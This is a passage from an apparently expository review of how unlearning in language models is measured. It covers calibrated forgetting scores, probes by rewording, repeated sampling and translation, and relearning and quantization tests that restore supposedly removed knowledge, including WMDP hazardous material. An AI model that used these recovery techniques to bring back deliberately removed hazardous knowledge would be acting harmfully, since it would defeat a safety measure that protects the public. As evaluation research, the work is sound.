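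On this score, none of the four actual unlearning methods tested came close to retraining. Two removed the forget set's watermark but also much of the retain set's. The other two preserved some of the retain set's influence but left much of the forget set's in place.

### A score that works only at the ends

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method to avoid needing a retain model. It compares the unlearned model with the public base model from before fine-tuning, which never saw the forget set either. Its score, DCUE, uses the probabilities each model gives to the key words in the answers.

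The two models would differ even after perfect unlearning, because one of them has also trained on the retain set. Miao and colleagues estimate this difference on similar questions that were not used for fine-tuning and subtract it. If the largest gap between the two models' distributions of probabilities is 0.45 on the forget set and 0.10 on the other questions, the corrected gap is 0.35. They convert the corrected gap into a p-value, as TOFU does for forget quality.

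They checked the score on models that had forgotten nothing and models that had never seen the forget set. As intended, it was practically 0 for the former and between 0.90 and 1 for the latter. They did not test any models in between, and the results for actual unlearning methods suggest that the score would be of little use for those. On Llama-2-7B with the largest forget set, the best of six methods scored 2.7 × 10⁻⁴², which is zero for any practical purpose even though it is about 700 million times the original model's score. Miao and colleagues print such multiples as a sign of effectiveness.

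DCUE therefore works as a pass-or-fail test. The corrected gap, before it is converted into a p-value, might better measure the degree of forgetting, but it would need its own calibration test.

### Information left in the layers

For image classifiers, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, measure what remains in the internal layers as an amount of information. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much a layer's activations reveal about whether an image belongs to the forget set. Jeon and colleagues estimate it by training a small network on the activations of each layer, and then calculate the Information Difference Index (IDI):

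IDI = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained)

Each term is the mutual information summed over the layers. If the totals are 0.84 for the original model, 0.72 for a retrained one and 0.77 for the unlearned one, the index is 0.05 / 0.12, or 0.42. Unlike in UDS, a higher value means that more information remains.

The formula again fixes the end points, at 1 for the original model and 0 for the retrained model. But the IDI can also fall below zero, for models that have lost more than a retrained one. A network with random weights scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. UDS could not show this because its maximum is 1. However, the IDI adds up positive and negative differences, so too much information in one layer can cancel too little in another and produce a perfect 0.

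Jeon and colleagues built a model to show the weakness of tests that look only at outputs. They retrained only the final layer of a classifier, in about six seconds, so that it would never name one category. The model got every picture in that category wrong, and it matched a retrained model more closely under membership inference than five published methods did. Its IDI was 1.000 because the layers that the index examines were unchanged from the original.

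They also have some evidence about the middle of the scale. They removed the final layer from several unlearned models and trained a new one on 2 percent of the data. Models with a high IDI recovered more of the forgotten category. Models from three unlearning methods got above 82 percent accuracy on it, compared with at most 41 percent for a retrained model. This supports the order of the scores but doesn't calibrate the distances between them, because the recovered accuracy is just another measurement and nobody knew in advance how much each model had forgotten.

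Mutual information is an attractive unit because a value of zero means that the activations contain no information about what is being measured. But the index divides by the difference between two particular models, so a score of 0.4 can represent different amounts of information on different datasets. The index also measures information about which images belong to the forget set, and Jeon and colleagues haven't applied it to language models, where a single layer may hold many separate facts about one author.

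### Half-trained models

In the tests of UDS and WaterDrum, each fact or text was either entirely in the training data or entirely out of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, come closer to testing degrees of forgetting for a single item. They ask how far a model's response to one training example has moved from the response of a model trained on that example towards the response of a model that never saw it.

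Their method interpolates between outputs, whereas the methods discussed earlier interpolated between weights. For each example, it takes the original model's confidence in the right answer and that of a "shadow" model that never saw the example. It places up to 100 steps between the two and estimates how likely the unlearned model's response is to exceed a typical response at each step. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to steps near the original model, to get a membership score from 0 to 1. Completeness of unlearning is 1 minus this score.

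To obtain known amounts, Wang and colleagues took image classifiers that had not seen the data and trained them on it until they performed like the original model. They saved 20 versions at equal intervals and labelled them 1/20, 2/20 and so on. The amount is therefore how far a model has progressed through training, and 0.5 means halfway.

A model's progress through training may not match how much it has learned. Suppose the probability of a right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.7 in the first quarter of training and then slowly to 0.9. At the end of that quarter the label is 0.25, but the model has already made three quarters of its gain. This mismatch would not affect Wang and colleagues' test, because they compare only the order of the scores with the order of the labels. For the same reason, the test can't show that equal differences in score are equal amounts of forgetting.

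Even the order is only moderately reliable. The Spearman correlation was between 0.48 and 0.71 on three image datasets. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on BBC news articles, it was 0.509, about the same as the 0.508 for RMIA, an existing membership inference test.

On Llama, the scores are also wrong at both ends of the scale. After retraining without a third of the articles, the average membership score of those articles was 0.33 instead of 0. The articles that stayed in the training data averaged 0.84. Perfect deletion therefore had a completeness of 0.67, which could be misread as "two thirds forgotten".

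The score did remain reliable under two tricks that change only the prompt and leave the weights untouched. One told the model to behave as if it had never seen the BBC articles, and the other gave it a garbled copy of each article. In both cases, the membership scores of the supposedly forgotten articles stayed at 0.90 or above.

Using half-trained models to stand for half-unlearned ones has another problem. Unlike a half-trained model, a half-unlearned model once knew the article fully, and may still hold it in its middle layers while giving it a low probability at the output, as the IdkDPO model did with "historical fiction". The two models could give the same response to the article and get the same completeness score, even if one would recover it much more easily.

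## Does the answer change when the question is reworded, repeated or translated?

Even a calibrated score depends on how the tester questions the model. In most benchmarks, the tester asks each question once, in one wording and in English, and takes the model's most probable answer. Users choose their own words, ask again when they don't like the answer, and write in other languages. When researchers vary these conditions, the measured forgetting usually changes, sometimes by a lot.

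### Other wordings

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) had models forget the answers to 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the *Challenger* disaster. Other language models wrote fifteen rewordings of each question. The tested model answered each rewording twice, once on its own and once after three questions and answers from the retain set, which were added to make it less likely to refuse. A fact counted as forgotten only if another language model judged every answer wrong.

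Accuracy on the forget set was higher in this worst case than when each question was asked once, by 31 percent for the original Llama-3.2-3B model and by up to 43 percent for unlearned versions. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the paper describes a rise from 61.1 to 78.6 percent on RWKU, the benchmark about public figures, as 17 percent. That rise is 17.5 points, but a relative increase of 29 percent. The original model's worst-case accuracy on the historical questions was 76 percent, so it presumably got about 45 percent right when asked once.

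The original model also improves, even though it hasn't unlearned anything. It has more chances to answer correctly, and a fact it has only partly learned may come out in one wording and not in another. The 43-point rise with RMU therefore can't all come from knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Much of it might have appeared without any unlearning.

The RWKU results allow a closer comparison. The task was to make Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, forget ten people, and each question had nine rewordings. The last two columns show each model's accuracy divided by the original model's.

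| Model | Accuracy, asked once (%) | Accuracy, worst case (%) | Share of original, asked once | Share of original, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1 | 78.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5 | 68.7 | 66% | 87% |
| DPO | 28.2 | 42.0 | 46% | 53% |
| NPO | 24.4 | 50.4 | 40% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 22.1 | 0% | 28% |

GradDiff's model seemed to have forgotten everything when asked once, but it could still give more than a fifth of the answers. For DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers to the true ones, the result depends on how we correct for the original model's own rise in accuracy. Rewording raised DPO's accuracy by 13.8 points and the original's by 17.5, so by subtraction it revealed nothing that DPO had hidden. But if we divide DPO's accuracy by the original's, the share left went up from 46 to 53 percent. Which correction is right depends on what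 counts as an equal amount of forgetting, and we can't determine that from the accuracies.

Rewording a question doesn't always bring forgotten facts back. The 43-point rise came from a short run of unlearning, five passes over the forget set. After a longer run that also trained on reworded questions, RMU's worst-case accuracy on the historical facts was 12 percent. With JensUn, the method Singh and colleagues propose, it was 0 percent, and the model still answered general requests nearly as well as the original.

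### Correct answers in other words

A model can also word its answer differently, which can make the probes overstate forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. A 1-billion-parameter model had learned the sentence "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After unlearning with NPO, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, because the two sentences share only three words. Both probes indicated substantial forgetting, although the model's answer still stated the fact.

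Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning. They say it happens because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others, and the answers that gain most tend to be those that were already likely. Suppose, for example, that the learned sentence has a probability of 0.90, a shorter correct answer 0.06 and a wrong answer 0.04. Unlearning cuts the first to 0.06, and the other two grow in proportion, to 0.56 and 0.38. The model still answers correctly 62 percent of the time, but a tester who checks only for the learned sentence finds it 6 percent of the time.

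The same probes can't distinguish forgetting from collapse. A model trained with gradient ascent answered another question by repeating "always", so it scored about zero on every probe.

A language model acting as judge can recognise a correct answer phrased in unfamiliar words. Singh and colleagues had six people check 360 of their judge's verdicts and found close agreement between the people and the judge.

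### Many answers to the same question

At each step, a language model gives every possible next word fragment a probability. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable fragment and so produces the same answer every time. Products more often pick fragments at random according to their probabilities, so an unlikely answer will eventually appear.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the effect of this. Their score, leak@k, is the expected value of the highest score among k independent answers to the same question, where a higher score means that an answer reveals more. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and reveals it with probability p, then

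leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each answer has a 1 percent chance of revealing the fact, leak@1 is 0.01, leak@64 is 0.47 and leak@128 is 0.72. The model's weights are the same in each case. Someone who asks once would probably conclude that the fact is gone, even though it would probably appear if they asked 128 times.

Part of the reason is that one fragment of an answer can be enough to make the model produce the rest. In an example from the paper, greedy decoding never picked the first fragment of the sensitive answer. When random sampling did pick it, the model assigned high probabilities to the fragments that followed.

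For a whole benchmark, leak@k is an average over questions, so the average chance of a leak per answer no longer determines leak@k at larger k. If every question has a 1 percent chance of leaking per answer, leak@128 is 0.72. If one question in a hundred always leaks and the rest never do, leak@128 is still 0.01. The table gives some of the results on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter model that had to forget 20 authors. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the true one.

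| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

PMC's answers leak 1 percent of the time on average. If every question had that same chance, leak@128 would be about 0.72, but it is 0.149, so the leaks must be concentrated in a few questions. LoUK's leak rate starts lower than BLUR-NPO's but ends higher as more answers are sampled, which suggests that LoUK left a small chance of a leak in many questions.

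The retain model's results show that an answer counted as a "leak" may be a guess. The model was never trained on the 20 authors, so it must have been guessing, yet at least one of its 128 answers was right for 62 percent of the questions. A score that takes the best of 128 answers gives credit for such guesses. In MUSE, for example, one question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The retain model's greedy answer was a string of meaningless codes, but one of its 64 random answers gave the correct number, 669. The tester can pick out that answer only by already knowing it.

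Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower values as better all the way to zero. Their method, RULE, looks for leaking answers during training and adds them to the forget set. Its leak@128 of 0.041 is low, but a model that had never seen the authors would guess right far more often, so RULE over-unlearns by the standard of a retain model.

### From one number to a curve

Reisizadeh and colleagues recognise that leak@k at one value of k doesn't describe how leakage grows. They therefore fit a curve with two parameters:

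leak@k = 1 − (1 − L₁) k^(−γ)

L₁ is the leakage from a single answer, and γ controls how fast leakage rises with more answers. The curve defined by these two numbers fits NPO well. With L₁ at 0.206 and γ at 0.223, it gives 0.73 at 128 answers, close to the measured 0.745. It fits LoUK rather badly, giving 0.29 at 8 answers and 0.52 at 128, while the measured values are 0.20 and 0.60.

These figures also depend on how freely the model samples. A common setting called top-p limits each choice to the most probable fragments that together reach a given share of the probability. With a top-p of 0.2, the model usually has only one or two fragments to choose from, and asking up to 128 times on TOFU made almost no difference. With a top-p of 1, which excludes nothing, leakage rose steeply with repeated asking. The developer of a closed model controls this setting, but anyone who has the weights can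 choose it.

Taking more samples doesn't reveal any remaining knowledge if the model no longer answers at all. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeatedly asked a model unlearned with NPO the biology questions from WMDP, and its accuracy stayed at 26 percent, about the level of guessing, however many times they asked. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time. When asked to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish. In contrast, a model unlearned with RMU leaked more as the number of samples rose.

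### Other languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test across languages in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They translated questions from TOFU and a similar benchmark, mostly by machine, into 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on the benchmarks' facts, separately in each of 27 languages, which produced 81 models. They then applied three unlearning methods to each one, using only the language in which it had learned the facts.

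Every model had a matching retain model, so the researchers could measure how much of the acquired knowledge was left:

share left = (unlearned − retain) / (original − retain)

This measure has the same form as the Information Difference Index, but each term is the average probability of the correct answers. Skow and colleagues stopped unlearning once no more than 5 percent was left in the training language, so one method running longer than another can't explain differences in other languages.

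| Knowledge removed (%) | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the training language | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.2 |
| Question in another language, answer in the training language | 91.0 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| Question and answer in another language | 81.8 | 110.5 | 63.5 |

RMU had removed all the knowledge by the first measure but less than two thirds by the last. In each model's worst language, an average of 75 percent of the knowledge remained. GradDiff's figure of 110.5 percent means that the correct answers had become less probable than in the retain model, but 26 percent of the knowledge still remained in the worst language. GradDiff's average obscures over-unlearning in some languages and incomplete forgetting in others.

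These percentages can be shares of small amounts. Fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in that language, but by an average of only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Skow and colleagues therefore counted a language only if the model had clearly learned the facts in it. This left about two thirds of the languages for two of the models and 30 percent for Llama. The most knowledge sometimes survived in a widely spoken language, such as Russian, which was the worst language for RMU in 27 of 70 models.

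Changing only the script of a question can change whether a fact seems forgotten. In one case, the researchers unlearned a fact about the invented author Kalkidan Abera using Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the right answer to a question in that alphabet fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

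Skow and colleagues also compared types of English rewording. After unlearning, the right answer was more probable when a question was reworded with a different modal verb (such as "can" or "might") than when it was reworded in other ways in 68 percent of comparisons. The figure was 78 percent before unlearning, so, as with Singh and colleagues' rewordings, some of what looks like incomplete unlearning is due to the reworded questions being easier to begin with.

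One remedy is to unlearn in every language. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, this lowered the share of answers revealing the full fact to 14 percent, compared with 55 percent after unlearning in English alone, but it raised the share of gibberish from 3 to 17 percent. When only three languages were used, the result depended on which three. In a set that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, between 29 and 66 percent of the knowledge remained in the other three languages, although all the models had reached the same level of forgetting in the languages used for unlearning.

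### Related text and mixed prompts

Someone who wants a model to forget a novel may also expect it to get worse at fan fiction based on the novel. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of expectation with "surrogate" forget sets, which are sentences related to the forget set but not in it.

To make the sentences, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and kept generated sentences to which the copy assigned a higher probability than the original did. Because training on the forget set made these sentences more probable, they presumably draw on it. The sentences also had to be fluent and far from the forget set in the model's internal activations.

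They then compared each surrogate set with the real forget set on unlearned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three models, three forget sets, two unlearning methods and seven scores gave 126 comparisons. In 77 of them (61 percent), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The surrogate sentences appeared less forgotten in 68 of these cases and more forgotten in the other nine. Differences this large occurred in 38 of 42 comparisons for a fantasy novel, 22 of 42 for biology texts from WMDP and 17 of 42 for a set of toxic comments.

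Jia and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, so the 61 percent doesn't estimate how often scores mislead in ordinary use. When they relaxed the requirement that the sentences be far from the forget set, the differences shrank, in some cases nearly to zero. They also didn't compare against a retain model, because they consider retraining impractical. Fluent sentences written by a language model are easy for language models to predict, so a model that had never read the novel might also give them scores that look like incomplete forgetting.

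Jia and colleagues consider requests to remove everything the model could have derived from a book. If only the book itself must be removed, the model may still contain details of the story from fan fiction, as a retain model would.

*SEPS* (2025) varies what else is in the prompt. Benchmarks normally test the forget set and the retain set separately, but a user might ask about both in one message. When a prompt contained both kinds of question, methods that don't train a particular reply tended to make the answers to the retain questions worse too. Methods that train a particular reply, such as a refusal, often worked on single questions but failed when the prompt contained several. A model can therefore score well on separate tests of forgetting and general ability but fail when one prompt requires both.

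### Rankings hold up better than amounts

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the methods almost always rank in the same order, regardless of the number of answers sampled (k) or the sampling setting, and that this order matches the one under greedy decoding. Their TOFU results mostly support this. They tested nine models at the least restricted sampling setting. Of the 36 possible pairs, only LoUK and BLUR-NPO swap order between 1 and 128 answers. On MUSE, one pair out of 15 swaps.

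The gaps between the methods are much less stable. NPO leaks about four times as much as LoUK with one answer, but 1.2 times as much with 128. A developer who only needs to pick the better of the two methods could use either test.

Singh and colleagues found something similar when they replaced ROUGE with their worst-case accuracy on RWKU, with no method moving more than one place in the ranking. But when the same judge marks both tests, NPO does better than DPO on a single wording and worse on the worst case, as the earlier table shows. Changing the language disrupts the ranking more. RMU removed slightly more than SimNPO in the training language, but much less when the question and answer were in another language.

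### The worst case as a score

If different ways of asking give different results, one option is to report the worst. Singh and colleagues argue that this fits the purpose of unlearning, since a person who asks for deletion wants the information to be unrecoverable. It doesn't help that person much if most wordings fail to retrieve the information but one succeeds. Jia and colleagues likewise think a score for removing knowledge should be the worst result over the forget set and related text.

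This score is the share of facts that the model gave correctly in response to at least one prompt. Its meaning is plain, and it has an advantage over the combined scores discussed earlier because nobody has to choose weights. It also suits the definition of suppression, since one success shows that the model can still produce the fact, provided the success wasn't a guess.

A worst-case score depends on the prompts tried as well as on the model. Adding prompts can raise it but never lower it, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same prompts. Within one family of prompts, the score may level off. When Singh and colleagues added fill-in-the-blank questions and hints, it rose by one point for one method and not at all for the others. But all of those prompts were in English, and the researchers acknowledge that other languages might expose failures their test misses. They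 want to establish that the knowledge was removed, but an accuracy of zero shows only that the prompts they tried failed to elicit it. The score also doesn't measure how much further training would restore the knowledge.

Repeated questioning also raises the chance of a lucky guess. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, independently each time, has a 99.997 percent chance of being right at least once in fifteen attempts. Singh and colleagues avoided such questions for this reason. But even a 2 percent chance of guessing a name becomes 45 percent over 30 independent attempts. The worst-case score therefore needs the same correction as any other score, made by testing the original model and a retain model on the same prompts, with the same number of answers.

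We can apply this correction to leak@k on TOFU with the formula that Skow and colleagues use. For GradDiff, the share of the knowledge left is 77 percent with one answer and 81 percent with 128, so the corrected result barely depends on k, the number of answers. For NPO, the share rises from 31 to 47 percent over the same range.

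## Can the effort needed to restore knowledge serve as the measure?

Relearning tests change the model's weights, whereas rewording a question does not. The tester trains the unlearned model further and sees how quickly the knowledge comes back. If the knowledge is really gone, restoring it should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. If it takes less, the model must have kept something, and the training saved might measure how much.

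### The savings score

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, measured human memory this way in a book of 1885. He learned lists of meaningless syllables by heart, waited, and then learned the same lists again. His savings score is

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn at first and 12 minutes to relearn a week later, the savings are 8/20, or 40 percent. The score can detect memory that a recall test misses, because someone who can't recite a single syllable may still relearn the list faster than they first learned it.

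Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, introduced a similar score for image classifiers, the anamnesis index:

index = training steps the unlearned model needs / training steps a retain model needs

Both models train until their accuracy on the forgotten categories is within a margin of the original model's, and Chundawat and colleagues suggest a margin of 5 to 10 percent. If the unlearned model needs 30 steps and the retain model needs 120, the index is 0.25, which corresponds to savings of 75 percent. The target is 1. A much lower value means that the unlearned model kept information, and a much higher one may mean that unlearning damaged the model badly enough for an outsider to notice.

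Ebbinghaus compared each relearning time with his own first learning time. The same comparison would be misleading for a language model, which may have first been trained on a fact while it was still learning English. An unlearned model that can still use English will learn any fact about an author faster than a model starting from scratch, even a fact that was never in its training data. The retain model has the same head start but was never trained on the forget set, so an unlearned model shows memory of that set only to the extent that it relearns faster than the retain model learns.

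On one type of network, the index clearly separated two unlearning methods, with values of 0.81 and 0.11 on CIFAR-10. It was unreliable on two other types, reaching 211 and 212 in two cases because the retain model hit the target after a single pass over the data. If the retain model had needed two passes, both values would have halved.

The index was also a perfect 1 for a classifier that still recognised 90 percent of the house-number photographs it was supposed to forget, while the original model recognised 81 percent. This classifier had nothing to relearn, so its index should have been 0. Presumably the software counted only whole passes, and counted at least one for each model.

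### Two ways to normalise

The result also depends on the accuracy the models have to reach. Here are invented figures for three models that train on the forgotten facts:

| Training steps | Original model (%) | Unlearned model (%) | Retain model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 60 | 25 |
| 30 | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 95 | 90 | 90 |

If the target is 60 percent, the unlearned model needs 10 steps and the retain model 30, so the savings are 67 percent. If the target is 90 percent, both need 80 steps and the savings are zero. Chundawat and colleagues added the margin because they saw some real classifiers regain much of their accuracy within a few steps and then take a very long time to regain the rest.

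A tester can instead fix the amount of training and use Skow and colleagues' formula for the share of knowledge left, replacing each model's answer probability with its accuracy after the same relearning. In the example, after 10 steps the unlearned model is 35 points above the retain model and the original model is 70 points above it, so the share left is 50 percent. The share is 57 percent after 30 steps and zero after 80, because by then the retain model matches the unlearned one. A long enough run hides any difference between the unlearned and retain models because it teaches both the facts in the test.

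### Training on some facts and testing others

Two studies from 2024 avoided this by training on one part of the forgotten material and testing on another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. This retraining should teach a retain model almost nothing about the 157 test facts, however long it lasts, so any knowledge of them that the unlearned model regains must already have been in its weights.

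Three of their four collections covered knowledge from the model's original training: historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. On these, retrained models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent. The fourth collection consisted of made-up birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. On this collection, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 percent for GradDiff and for training on random wrong answers.

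A recovery rate of 35 percent overstates how much of the knowledge was left, because a model that never had the knowledge would also get some questions right. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it answered 31.2 percent of the test questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. If the original model gets 95 percent right, a recovery rate of 35 percent is an accuracy of about 33 percent, and the share of knowledge left, measured from that 31.2 percent, is only about 3 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would be a share of about 82 percent, so the correction is larger when the recovery rate is low.

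Deeb and Roger also checked the calibration of their method at one end of the scale, using a model in which they knew the facts were suppressed but fully present. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, leaving the first half unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35 percent, but retraining on some of them soon brought accuracy on the others back to 83 percent.

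They reject relearning time as a measure because it lacks a reliable baseline: nobody knows how many steps would prove removal. A retain model, trained without the data to be forgotten, would provide a baseline, but one seldom exists for knowledge from the original training. Their own test could miss facts that an unlearning method had hidden in separate parts of the model, because recovering one would not help recover the others. It also doesn't work for a skill such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

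In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on related material that left out the answer. On TOFU, they retrained an unlearned Phi-1.5 on questions about some of an author's books and checked whether it could name a book missing from those questions. In another test, a model relearned the name Hermione Granger from Harry Potter passages that never mention her. After light unlearning, the retrained models produced the missing words more than 70 percent of the time. Retraining on harmless public articles also restored answers on WMDP's hazardous subjects.

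Hu and colleagues recovered less knowledge when unlearning had run longer. More relearning didn't always recover more. On TOFU, the success rate fell for every unlearned model once relearning went past 40 steps. A tester who checks only at the end of a long run may therefore miss knowledge that was recoverable earlier.

### Similar sentences restore more than similar topics

In a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, training on text closer to the forgotten topic restored more knowledge. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that the benchmark used different amounts of training for different text collections. When they allowed every collection the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the closer text's advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum"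 restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

They then compared topic and syntax directly on TOFU. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model unlearn ten authors and tested it with questions that gave a place and date of birth and required the author's full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other contained questions in the same form as the test, but about different authors. They measured similarity in wording by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, scaled so that 1 means identical. The questions about different authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

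| Relearning steps | Same topic, exact name | Same syntax, exact name | Same syntax, similar meaning | Same syntax, language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 23 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 47 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

Questions on the same topic restored no names, even though many of them contained the names being tested. The three ways of detecting a leak correlate above 0.99, so the choice of detector hardly affects which text is found to restore more. It somewhat affects the measured amount, since after 35 steps 70 percent of the names count as recovered under one detector and all of them under another.

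Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the uniform wording of TOFU's answers. Unlearning lowers the probability of the recurring phrase "The full name of the author is" more than that of the name. Training on text about other people that contains the same phrase restores the phrase, and the model then produces the name too. Fast relearning can therefore result from repetitive wording in the forget set as well as from knowledge the model has retained.

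The names in this experiment, like the birthdays Deeb and Roger used, came from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger had suspected that such facts are easier to remove, but Yoon and colleagues recovered most of the names using suitable text.

The effort also depends on how the tester trains the model. Yoon and colleagues found that low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights, restored forgotten names faster than training all the weights, although it uses far less computation.

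### How much text it takes

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured effort in amounts of text. They applied 100 deletion requests in a row to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using gradient ascent. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on it fell from 78.9 percent to zero. They then retrained the model on different kinds of text, in amounts given here as a share of the forget set's size:

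| Amount of text | From the forget set (%) | From the retain set (%) | Unrelated text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

A tester would need ten times as much unrelated text as text from the forget set to restore accuracy to about 66 percent. With a budget of 10 percent, the same model can seem to have recovered almost all of the knowledge or none of it, depending on the kind of text used. The three kinds of text give much closer results when the budget is 100 percent.

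Some of the recovery in the last column is probably general ability coming back, which also helps with abstracts the model has never seen. Gradient ascent had probably ruined the model's ability to predict any text. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate (the size of each training step), accuracy on the retain set dropped from 65.5 to 6.2 percent. Unrelated text can't teach a model the deleted abstracts, so any recovery beyond this general improvement would be strong evidence that the model still had them. A retain model's score would show how much of the recovery is general, but Xu and colleagues considered retraining too computationally demanding.

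### When slow relearning means damage

Two models can score the same before relearning and very differently afterwards. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the forget set to 0.0 percent at two learning rates. After relearning, the model trained at the lower rate was back at 77.2 percent, while the one trained at a rate twelve times as high reached 0.2 percent. By a savings score, the second model has forgotten almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the retain set was also close to zero and stayed there, so it had lost practically everything.

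Xu and colleagues therefore classify forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether performance on the retain set also drops. The ideal is irreversible forgetting with no loss of performance on the retain set, but their main experiments never produced it.

They also propose a number for predicting reversibility before retraining the model. At each layer, they find the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most and measure how far the average activation has moved in that plane. The average of these distances over all layers is called the mean PCA distance, after principal component analysis, the technique used to find the directions. It worked well for Yi-6B, where models with a distance of about 10 to 12 recovered and those with a distance of about 133 did not.

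A given distance does not mean the same thing in every model. After gradient ascent, a version of Qwen3-14B with a distance of 40 returned to 77.0 percent accuracy, while the Llama model that stayed at 0.2 percent had a distance of only 34. A developer would need to calibrate the distance for each model by running the relearning tests that the distance is supposed to replace. Xu and colleagues themselves conclude that no single metric can reliably certify lasting unlearning.

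### Recovery after quantization

Forgotten knowledge can come back without any training. According to Singh and colleagues, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (ICLR 2025) showed that storing an unlearned model's weights at lower precision can restore knowledge that several methods had apparently removed.

Rounding can undo small changes. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Quantization rounds both to 0.3, and the change disappears. If most changes are this small, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original. This is especially likely with methods that protect general ability by changing the weights very little.

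Later results show that quantization doesn't always restore knowledge. When Xu and colleagues stored their ruined Yi-6B in 4 bits, its accuracy on the forget set stayed at 0.00 percent, but relearning on the forget set raised it to 78.2 percent. Singh and colleagues found little or no recovery at 8 or 4 bits after applying their own unlearning method, JensUn.

Quantization can't supply a savings score because it involves no effort that a tester could count. It works as a probe when unlearning made only small changes to the weights, so a model can pass the test because the changes were large, even if they didn't remove the targeted knowledge.

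### Models that resist relearning

The unlearning method JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set. After 400 steps of unlearning, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on other subjects, on the retain set and on part of the forget set, and little of the forgotten knowledge returned. This is surprising because Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse were the easiest to restore, recovering almost fully within a few steps. The length of the unlearning may explain the difference. Gradient ascent can raise the model's error without limit, so long runs ruin the model. JensUn's training objective is bounded, so it can run for hundreds of steps without much damage.

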